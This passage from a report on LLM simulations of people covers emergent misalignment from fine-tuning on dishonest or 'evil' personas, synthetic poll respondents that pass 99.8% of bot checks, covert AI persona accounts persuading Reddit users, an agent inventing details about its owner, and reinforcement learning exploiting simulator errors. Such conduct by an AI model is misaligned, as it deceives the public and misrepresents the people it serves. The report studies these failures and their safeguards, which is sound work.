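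In one version of the game, agents had to take enough to cover their running costs or drop out. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% went bankrupt, although they could have taken more without harming the others. They seem to have followed the familiar story about sharing a scarce resource rather than the rules of the game.

### Base models, human data and mixed populations

If post-training causes these distortions, one remedy is to use the base model. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02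 to 0.16 over four generations. Adding details about the participant, such as age and education, made almost no difference to either kind of model.

Base models are harder to use than post-trained ones. They continue a text instead of following instructions, so the researcher has to write the simulation as a document for the model to complete. They also haven't been trained to decline harmful requests, and companies don't always release them. Base models have distortions too. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the pull towards cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was stronger in the base version of one small Llama model than in the post-trained version.

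Another remedy is to fine-tune a model on records of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of their data, predicted people's responses better than it had before fine-tuning, even in experiments it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. But the Columbia researchers' digital twins did worse when built on Centaur than when built on GPT. Centaur's gain may not carry over to a different task, or the older Llama model it is built on may be too weak.

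Zhou and colleagues also tested four models fine-tuned to behave like users or characters. These scored between 47 and 67 on a 100-point index of similarity to human customers. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and human groups compared with one another scored 93. The fine-tuned models were mostly small and followed complex instructions poorly. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

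The third remedy is to run the population on several models. This adds variety that may have little to do with the people the agents portray. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a social network of 40 agents on four models and rotated which model played which persona. The model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and the persona only 5.6%. If the transport researcher gave one model to the shift workers and another to the office staff, she could easily mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the commuters. Rotating the models avoids this confusion but multiplies the number of runs.

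Mixing models doesn't always help teams either. In Yao and colleagues' debates without a judge, a Qwen and a Llama together got 81.0% of the common-sense questions right, while two Qwens or two Llamas got about 83.7%. But in debates with three agents, two Qwens and a Llama did slightly better than three Qwens.

### Training a model to behave badly

Suppose the transport researcher finds her simulated passengers too honest, so she fine-tunes a model on thousands of invented conversations in which fare dodgers lie to inspectors. The dishonesty could spread beyond the role, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original case, training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with other kinds of training.

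Character training can cause it too. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on an "evil" character showed the trait even on harmless prompts. They kept their general abilities, so an ordinary test of competence wouldn't expose the problem. If the authority later used the fare-dodger model to answer real passengers' questions, it might mislead them.

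The form of the training data seems to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The researcher's invented conversations are closer to the riskier synthetic data. They might even make the simulation worse, since *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray different people.

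Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues could restore a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples, but the same examples might also remove the behaviour the researcher wanted to simulate. Writing the dishonesty into the persona prompt, as Fu did with aggression, is safer because it leaves the model unchanged. If that fails and she fine-tunes a model, she should keep it out of the authority's other systems and give it no access to email or payments.

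## Misuse of synthetic people and synthetic opinion

A simulated commuter does little harm as long as everyone who sees its answers knows that no person gave them. But if the transport authority asks only its 500 agents and then announces that 62% of passengers support the new fare, it misleads the public and leaves passengers without a say. If the authority polls real passengers, a fraudster could mislead it by adding fake respondents. An opponent of the fare could fill a passengers' forum with invented commuters, so that passengers misjudge what others think. The authority could also build a digital twin of a passenger without asking her, or test slogans on simulated passengers until it finds one that persuades real passengers.

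### A poll of Americans without any Americans

Every respondent in Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) was simulated by Aaru, a company that sells synthetic respondents, but the poll presents their answers as the views of "Americans" on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. It reports that 88% consider these deaths a serious problem and 78.8% want more federal funding to prevent them. It also reports that nearly 60% said they or someone close to them had experienced complications, although these experiences were simulated too. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation only at the end of the release, where it also claimed that the method avoids bias.

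The figures on complications are the most troubling. A model can at least try to predict opinions, but here the release describes experiences that nobody reported. It puts the share of rural respondents with experience of complications at 67.7%, over 11 points higher than elsewhere. A health official might move money to rural clinics because of that gap. The gap could be real, but confirming it would require medical records or real patients.

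The news site Axios reported the results as the views of American adults. It later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, according to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*. The release and the correction are strong evidence that synthetic figures have passed as public opinion. They don't show whether any politician acted on the figures or how differently real Americans would have answered.

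Two hoaxes from 2026 show how widely false polling numbers can spread. The pollsters made up their data, and neither hoax is known to have involved simulated voters. In *Synthetic everything is warping America*, the journalist Rothschild (2026) reports that a firm called Median Strategies published a poll putting one candidate 23 points ahead in a Wisconsin primary that her rival won by half a point. The mayor of Los Angeles cited another of the firm's polls as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post.

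The second firm, Wedgewood Polls, got its numbers into several aggregators, websites that collect and average polls. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, explain that their aggregator had asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewed its stated methods. They exposed the fraud only after Wedgewood sent them raw data. By then, chatbots were repeating the numbers. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, found Wedgewood polls in 869 of 151,872 AI answers about the midterm elections. These answers made up only about 0.6% of the total, but they covered 15 of the 63 races studied, and most cited aggregators as their source.

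An honestly labelled synthetic poll can also be mistaken for a poll of real people if someone drops the label, as Axios did. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that if companies train models on synthetic answers published as human data, the new models will learn the old ones' mistakes. This worry is reasonable, but so far it is a prediction.

### Fake respondents in real surveys

Many online surveys are opt-in, so anyone can sign up and earn a small reward for each questionnaire. An AI agent can adopt a persona and fill in the answers much faster than a person. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, the survey methodologist Courtney Kennedy imagines a fraudster with five fake accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, which would bring in $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel by mailing randomly chosen home addresses, and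 a member who let AI answer would make about $22.

A few fakes can change a close result. If 48% of passengers support the fare, and 5% of the respondents are fakes who all say yes, the poll will show

0.95 × 48 + 5 ≈ 50.6%.

Fake respondents distort estimates of rare answers more than common ones. If 1% of passengers have been robbed on a train and 4% of poll respondents are fakes who say yes to everything, the poll's estimate will be about 5%, or about five times the true rate.

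*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a synthetic respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the usual quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Researchers therefore can't assume that a coherent set of answers came from a person.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that the agent didn't have to get into a survey by itself, because a human had given it the link. Companies that manage survey panels also follow each account over time, check its device and look for suspicious patterns across members, and Westwood didn't test the agent against these defences. The reply also criticises Westwood for withholding the code, although releasing it might have helped fraudsters. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which runs such a panel,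 and another used to advise the company. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

Prolific also funded a search for AI in real survey data, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were mostly poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, therefore suspects that older, scripted bots produced the flagged answers.

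This is the best evidence on how common the problem is, but it depends on Prolific's detector. In a trial, the detector correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. It missed none of the AI surveys, so its true miss rate for agents of that kind is probably below 2.4%. But the trial used only five AI systems, and a fraudster would choose or build one that avoids detection. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. The study also recruited participants with high approval ratings, so less selective surveys may contain more fakes.

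Careless and dishonest humans have probably been a larger problem for online opt-in polls than AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey that asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four things that almost nobody has done. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. Only 1% of written answers looked AI-written. However, Pew collected the data in November 2024 and could detect AI answers only when their style was obvious.

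Removing the bogus respondents proved difficult. When Pew kept only people it could match to a national voter database, it lost 64% of the sample. Among those who remained, the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions rose from 7% to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names and some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched.

Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026) describes how bad opt-in data led YouGov, a large polling company, to fully retract a finding about churchgoing among young people. The case shows the harm contaminated surveys can do, but it isn't evidence that AI agents contaminated this one.

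### Invented members of real communities

The software for a simulated social network needs little change to post on a real one. Members of a passengers' forum would take a simulated commuter for a real one. One operator could run many such agents and have them support each other, making a minority view look popular. The forum's ranking algorithm might then show the view to more people, some of whom might adopt it because everyone else seemed to hold it.

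Part of this already happens in marketing. Rothschild describes paid networks of accounts that promote songs, films and celebrities until algorithms spread the posts and real attention follows. It is unclear whether AI writes their posts. In politics, faking grassroots support is called astroturfing. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) lists AI-written posts from fake supporters among campaigns' uses of AI, but it studied how the public reacts to such practices, so it can't show how common or effective they are.

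The best-known experiment took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that these comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, but the researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry.

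The experiment is good evidence that AI personas can take part in a community for months under false identities. The evidence on persuasion is weaker because no study has been published. The accounts also argued separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a crowd of agents that appear to agree would affect people.

### Copies of particular people

Language models can imitate real people as well as invent fake forum members. In a study described by 404 Media, researchers gave a language model Wikipedia biographies of people who had appeared on *Question Time*, a British television debate programme, and had it answer audience questions in their place. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers.

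Some of that advantage may come from polish, since people on live television hesitate and wander off the point. The result is still fairly strong evidence that a fake statement attributed to a public figure could deceive people. Such a statement would harm both the audience and the supposed speaker, who would have to deny words that sound more like them than what they actually say.

Private people can also be harmed by models that simulate them. Suppose the transport authority builds a commuter's twin from her travel card records and social media posts. The twin might misrepresent her, or it might correctly predict which party she votes for, which she has chosen to keep private. Either could harm her without her ever learning that the twin exists. Agreeing to take part in an ordinary survey doesn't amount to consent for a model to answer further questions on the person's behalf.

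### Campaign messages and simulated voters

Political parties have long tested their messages on focus groups, where perhaps six to ten voters discuss a subject with a moderator. A simulated group takes hours to arrange instead of weeks. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party can responsibly use one.

Their first condition concerns the purpose of the simulation. A party that wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking about it needs real voters, even when the stakes are low, because simulated voters agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. If the party only wants to compare a few messages, a simulation can help, but the requirements are stricter when a mistake would do more harm.

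| What the results will affect | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas made by prompting alone, or agents based on voter data |
| Decisions the party can reverse, such as how to divide its resources | Agents based on voter data, preferably corrected with input from real people |
| Paid advertising and the targeting of voters | Agents corrected with input from real people, followed by tests on real voters |

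Novelli and colleagues give the example of an imaginary party choosing among three campaign messages. Simulated swing voters like A best, B second and C hardly at all. Real focus groups also like A, though they doubt it for different reasons, and respond most strongly to B. The party chooses B, uses a simulation to look for weaknesses an opponent might attack, and tests the revised message on a live group before paying for advertisements. If it had trusted the simulated ranking, it would have chosen A. A simulation is therefore safer for shortening a list than for picking the winner, although an invented campaign can't show how often the procedure works.

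Because simulations are cheap, a faction within a party could also rerun one until it gets the answer it wants, and leaders might start choosing policies by their simulated popularity. Novelli and colleagues recommend that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it, with outside audits when the stakes are high. They also fear that a party that stops holding real focus groups will lose the skill of interpreting them, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm.

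They would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, tuning messages to keep particular groups from voting, and optimising disinformation. The last two uses are easy to condemn, but the first ban is harder to apply because swing voters may have supported the other party last time, and a fair criticism of its record is also an attack.

It is unclear how much a campaign gains by tuning its messages on agents. For *Marginal Moments*, an exercise clearly labelled as a simulation, the polling company Ipsos showed AI personas statements by local candidates during the 2024 British election. Four in five personas came to prefer a candidate from a party they hadn't previously preferred. Agents this easy to persuade may be poor guides to what will persuade real voters. But they could still be useful to a dishonest campaign if it can cheaply try thousands of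 message variants on them and then test the best ones on real people.

As with surveys, simulated voters or customers are easiest to justify when they only help to prepare research with real people. Ipsos likewise expects its personas to be most useful in early creative work. Harvard's Ash Center goes further, pointing out that simulated constituents can answer follow-up questions and provide more data on groups too small to poll reliably. But simulation is riskiest for small groups. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Ricottone, 2026) summarises a report by a task force of American survey researchers, which found synthetic answers too uniform, especially for marginalised groups and emotionally charged topics.

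### What organisations have to disclose

The clearest rules come from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading professional body in the field. Its members amended AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June, three months after the maternal health release. Under the new code:

- Only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers must identify any cases created with AI.
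- Researchers should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data.
- They must describe how they generated the answers, and make it clear to readers if a sample mixes people with simulations.
- They must disclose what they used AI for and how humans checked its work.

These rules would have required Heartland Forward to choose another title and explain its method more fully. But the code is a professional standard, not a law. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow it and can investigate complaints, but it doesn't certify anyone's competence.

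Aggregators can add pressure by refusing to list a pollster. According to *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), FiftyPlusOne excludes synthetic polls and those that mix real respondents with simulated ones, and it requires pollsters who work for political clients to name their sponsors. The Wedgewood case shows the weakness of any such rule, since a pollster who invents data can also invent a description of its methods.

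Laws and platform rules mostly address other parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, so an organisation needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process them. California prohibits bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. Meta bans networks of fake accounts that work together to mislead people, whether or not AI runs them.

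These disclosure rules leave large gaps. They hardly apply to a political party that tests its messages on agents built from population statistics and keeps the results private, because the party processes no one's personal data and deceives nobody about who is human. Voters see the finished advertisement but don't learn how the party arrived at it. The rules also do little about fraudsters and operators of fake accounts, who depend on concealment and have to be caught by other means.

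### When the simulation is accurate

If better models correct the errors that Smith and Verasight found in synthetic surveys, there will be much less reason to object that the results give a false picture of opinion or that they misrepresent some groups more than others.

Several other objections will become stronger as simulations become more accurate. A twin that predicts a passenger's vote correctly 95% of the time reveals her politics. More lifelike agents would be harder to detect in surveys and forums, and a campaign that wanted to mislead voters could practice on more accurate copies of them. Greater fidelity may also require more personal data, which is why Novelli and colleagues don't assume that the most realistic simulation is the best.

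Accurate predictions also make it more tempting not to ask people at all. Pew Research Center expects AI to get better at imitating answers but regards asking real people as the point of polling, because it gives them a voice. Even if a prediction that 55% of passengers support the fare were exactly right, passengers would have had no chance to object, change their minds after hearing the reasons, or raise a problem the authority hadn't thought of. A nurse might point out that her hospital is about to change its shift times, which no survey on fares would have asked about.

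Political leaders can also influence the opinion they claim to report. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks, then repeat it until it shapes people's sense of reality. A later poll might seem to confirm the simulation partly because respondents had heard the simulation's results.

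An accurate simulation needs new human answers to stay accurate. FiftyPlusOne warns of a loop in which synthetic data comes from polls, polls come to include synthetic data, and actual opinion gets lost. If the transport authority stopped surveying passengers because its agents had matched the last three surveys, it couldn't tell when the agents stopped matching passengers' views.

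## Systems that combine simulation with real tasks

The transport authority's planners read their simulation's results before deciding what to do. In a hybrid system, simulated behaviour instead trains, tests or guides agents that do real tasks, so a flaw in the simulation can lead to a wrong action before anyone notices the flaw.

Simulated behaviour can affect the real world in four ways. The dental practice might train an agent to answer its telephone through conversations with simulated patients. It might also test the agent on simulated patients before it takes real calls. The transport authority might use its simulator to rank 20 fare schemes and adopt the top-ranked one. Finally, people might have agents represent them in a shared space, where the agents arrange meetings or spend money on their behalf.

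### Doctors trained on simulated patients

*Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual hospital in which the patients, nurses and doctors are all agents. Its 42 doctor agents learn by treating patients for a total of 339 diseases.

1. The software chooses a disease, such as shingles. A language model invents a patient who has it, using an online medical encyclopaedia to fill in the age, medical history, symptoms and test results. Another agent checks the record against the medical sources.
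2. A doctor agent sees the record but not the name of the disease. It looks up similar patients and any rules it has learned, then chooses tests, a diagnosis and a treatment.
3. If the answer is right, the case joins the doctor's library. If it is wrong, the doctor compares it with the correct answer and writes a rule, for example that people over 50 are more likely to get shingles. The software keeps the rule only if it works.

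The underlying language model stays the same, and only the library and the rules grow. After the doctors trained on 20,000 simulated patients in each department, their diagnostic accuracy on new simulated patients rose from 77.0% to 95.3%.

But the new patients came from the same generator as the old ones, so a doctor agent could improve just by learning how the generator describes each disease. If the encyclopaedia included the rash of shingles but not the pain that can come days before it, the doctor agent would learn to look for a rash. It would score well in the virtual hospital but miss shingles in a real patient who comes in before the rash appears. The agent that checks the records wouldn't catch the gap if it relied on the same encyclopaedia.

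Li and colleagues also tested the doctors on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and called this their real-world evaluation. GPT-4o answered 88.2% correctly on its own and 92.2% with the library and rules, so some of what the simulation produced was useful outside it. The gain was 16 points for the older GPT-3.5 but only 1.1 for o1-preview, the strongest model in the comparison. The simulated hospital may therefore have mostly supplied knowledge that better models already had.

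Exam questions also present the relevant facts together, which patients rarely do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Language models that read the full scenario named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on related MedQA questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

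The conversations lost information in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 70% of conversations, but people often didn't include it in their answers. The participants weren't ill, and the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may well ask better questions, but we can't tell from exam scores.

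Tsinghua University, where Li and colleagues developed Agent Hospital, says its AI hospital for real patients builds on the technology of the virtual one. *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) reports extended trials in six hospitals in Beijing and two in Guangxi, most recently with members of the public. Patients type in their symptoms at home and receive a preliminary assessment. The article gives no figures on accuracy or on patients' health.

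The project's lead scientist told China Daily that a human doctor still makes the final decision and signs it. This is a sensible safeguard for hospital diagnoses, but it does less to protect someone who reads a reassuring assessment at home and decides not to go to the hospital.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Developers also use simulated people to teach assistants how to hold a conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training carries over to real users. They trained copies of the same small assistant and changed only the simulated user it talked to. After each conversation, two other language models scored the assistant's replies, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise those scores.

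In the simplest version, the researchers prompted an ordinary language model to play the user. The assistant's scores rose during training, but when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. In another version, the researchers fine-tuned the simulated user on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT's models. People preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

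Suh and colleagues blame the role-playing model's predictability. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so an assistant that has only encountered orderly users is unprepared for them. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on the conversation. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only if it had been trained on human messages.

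These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that customers simulated by fine-tuned models resembled people less than those simulated by the best general-purpose models. Suh and colleagues built their successful simulator by much the same method as one of those fine-tuned models. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Zhou and colleagues' customers had to follow detailed instructions, which the small fine-tuned models did poorly, while Suh and colleagues' users had only a general goal.

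*MIMESIS* (2026) builds a simulated user from human conversations and training in 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulated user outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, even when tested with nine unfamiliar simulators. This is much better evidence than success with the training simulator alone, although the nine simulators could share a fault that people don't have. Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulators gave the same pattern as their human study, which is some reason to trust such tests. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also reports that, for UserRL, tests with real people confirmed the benefit of training on simulated users.

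### Simulated customers and markets as tests

Zhou and colleagues' airline and shopping tasks come from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, using a description of who the customer is and what they want. The agent talks to this simulated customer and looks up and changes records in a database, and a program checks whether the records end up correct. If the simulated customers are more patient and better organised than real ones, a company that relied on such a test might replace its telephone staff with an agent that can't cope with many of its actual customers.

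The automatic check can also be misleading. When people played the customers, they judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A satisfied customer doesn't prove that the check was wrong, since the agent may have granted a refund that company policy forbids. But a single pass rate can't measure both whether the agent followed the rules and whether it served the customer well.

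In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at which customers the simulation misrepresents. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed successfully.

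By design, the agent's average success with simulated customers across the six levels was 50%. Its average with Americans was similar, at 45.2%, but the results differed more at some levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Chance may explain some of this, because five runs are few. An agent that can do a task one time in ten will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

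The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though this age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers and Indian participants. A shop that tested its agent only on simulated customers could fail to notice that some real customers were getting much worse service.

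Medical tests have similar problems. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the results were better and less varied than with people, and only weakly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients more difficult in *VeriSim*, where patients may forget dates, ramble, panic or hide embarrassing facts. A separate checker compares each medical claim with the patient's record to keep confused patients from inventing symptoms.

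With these patients, the diagnostic accuracy of seven open-weight models fell by 15 to 25 percentage points. In one example, a model recognised a heart attack in six turns when the patient was clear, but misdiagnosed it after 14 turns when the same patient was vague. The size of the fall depends on how much confusion the researchers added, so the result shows a weakness but not how often it would matter with real patients.

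Some researchers check the simulated person directly. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged whether each of the patient's turns agreed with the medical record and whether a real patient might have said it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent and reports that the customer's most common failure hardly affected the agent's score. But the customer's score measures how well it follows its instructions, so a customer could score perfectly and still be more patient than real customers are.

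Zhou and colleagues told one model playing a customer how people had behaved in their study. Some features of its behavior improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Markets can also serve as tests. Chen and colleagues describe an auction in which researchers rate the agents' bidding skill. An agent could rank first by exploiting cautious opponents, then lose its owner's money against people who bid more aggressively.

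### Choosing the best of 20 policies

A simulator serves as an adviser when someone uses it to compare options and then carries out the one that does best in the simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* examines whether the people who run AI benchmarks should publish their questions and scoring weights or keep them private. Simulated AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds, dividing their budgets between research, safety and product. For each benchmark, the simulation compares a company's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match what the benchmark measures.

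Keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few. An organisation that acted on the general result might therefore make the wrong benchmark private and mislead the customers who rely on it. The researchers also set the customers' needs by hand, and those choices partly affect the gap. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test and don't claim that it predicts real markets.

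Even an unbiased simulator can mislead someone who uses it to choose the best option. Suppose the transport authority scores 20 fare schemes, each of which would really move 10% of passengers out of the peak. The simulator's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Some schemes will score too high and others too low. The authority picks the scheme with the highest score, so it will probably overestimate how many passengers that scheme would move.

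Assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so on average the winner looks better than it is by

1.87 × 3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

The winning scheme therefore appears to move 15.6% of passengers, although every scheme moves only 10%. If the authority has decided to cut its peak timetable for any scheme that moves at least 15%, it will make the cut and leave passengers stranded. The average overstatement grows with the number of schemes compared, from 3.5 points with five to 7.5 with 100.

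The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the simulated passengers are too willing to change trains, every score will be too high. A shared error like this doesn't affect which scheme scores highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, choosing the highest score adds only about 4 points of overstatement on top of the shared error.

Real schemes also differ in quality. Suppose their true effects follow a normal distribution, also with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are again independent. The winner will then score about 7.9 points above the average scheme, and about half of that advantage will be real. The simulator has helped the authority find a good scheme, but the simulated score is a poor estimate of the scheme's true effect.

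The remedy is to measure the winning scheme again with evidence that wasn't used to choose it. If the simulator's errors come from chance differences between runs, new runs of that scheme are enough, and in the original example its average score should fall to about 10%. If the errors come from a fixed fault, such as agents that overreact to the word "discount", new runs will repeat them. The authority then needs a trial with real passengers, and it should base its forecast on the trial alone. If it tries three equally good schemes and keeps the best, the winner's score will again be too high, though by less. With the same 3-point error in each trial, the excess would be about 2.5 points.

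Training an agent on a simulator involves similar selection, because reinforcement learning keeps changes that raise the simulated score, including those that only exploit the simulator's errors. This may partly explain why Suh and colleagues' first assistant did better with its simulated user but not with people.

### A village where agents represented their owners

In June 2026, residents of a temporary village in California used 239 personal AI agents over four weeks. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, an account by the organisers, reports that the agents could read the village calendar, sign their owners up for events and negotiate with one another. Each agent acted on a representation of its owner, much as a digital twin does, but its actions had real effects.

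To arrange introductions, the agents collected 505 requests from residents, ranging from finding a co-founder to rehoming an 85-pound dog. The system found 9,688 possible matches, and the agents questioned each other about them on their owners' behalf, usually for no more than two exchanges. They then suggested 572 introductions to residents. The people involved accepted 147 of these, about a quarter, and began chatting.

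Residents made the final decision on these introductions, which limited the harm if an agent was wrong about its owner. One early tester's agent invented details about its owner. A match based on those details might have led to an awkward conversation, which either person could have ended.

The village's community fund lacked that protection. Residents created 82 "Sims", personas with written values, to help divide $10,000 among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, the participating Sims estimated how much good different amounts of money would do, and a program combined their estimates to allocate $1,000. Funded proposals included 3D-printer filament, a trauma-imaging study and a hat made from recycled fishing nets.

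The owners did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One owner reported that their Sim had voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote, but two comments are too few to judge how well the 82 Sims represented their owners. If a Sim misread its owner's values, it directed real money towards something its owner might not have supported.

Agents that served their owners well could still cause trouble for the village. Together, they used up a shared supply of credits for running the models, and some residents had more promising people to meet than they had time for. The agents also had a public forum similar to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), two apparently different agents once posted in turn on the forum from the same account. Anyone who counted names to measure residents' support for an idea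 could have counted one resident twice.

Before the village opened, its newsletter, Edge Esmeralda (2026), promised preregistered hypotheses, surveys before and after, and a formal report by September. It predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones. The organisers' later account gives counts and anecdotes but doesn't compare the two groups. The 147 accepted introductions don't show that the agents helped people make more acquaintances, since people who spend weeks in the same village might have met anyway. Next time, the organisers want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two.

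### Separate checks and a test of the whole

Hybrid systems seem to blur the division between task-solving teams and simulated populations. Suh and colleagues judge a simulated user by how well assistants trained with it perform with real people. By that standard, a simulated patient doesn't have to be realistic. The best one for training the dental practice's telephone agent might be more confused than any real patient.

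But if the practice then uses the same simulated patients to estimate how many calls the agent will handle correctly, their exaggerated confusion becomes a fault, because the estimate is about real patients. The division between task-solving and simulation therefore still holds, but as with Werewolf, it applies to each use of a system rather than to the system as a whole.

| Route | Check on the simulation | Check on the real task |
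|---|---|---|
| Training | Do the simulated patients cover the situations the agent will meet? | Does the agent do well with real patients, under supervision? |
| Testing | Do simulated customers cause the same successes and failures as people in each group? | Does the ranking of agents hold when people repeat some of the tasks? |
| Advice | Did the simulator predict the effects of earlier policies? | Does the chosen policy work in a fresh trial? |
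| Representation | Do owners agree with what their agents say about them? | Do the owners and the community benefit from the agents' actions? |

Testing the parts separately is still not enough. Bean and colleagues' models could identify the right conditions, and their participants could describe symptoms and read advice, but together they often failed. In the village, agents that were helpful individually overloaded the resources they shared. The dental practice should also test the whole system, perhaps by having the receptionist listen to the agent's first few hundred calls and take over when a patient gets stuck.

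## Controlled experiments on groups of AI agents

When the agents in the California village used up their shared credits, the organisers had a practical problem, whether or not people would have done the same. Researchers can look for such problems in advance by putting a group of agents in a controlled setting and watching what the group does. They are then studying the agents as an AI collective rather than as a simulated population.

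### Agents as samples of AI behaviour

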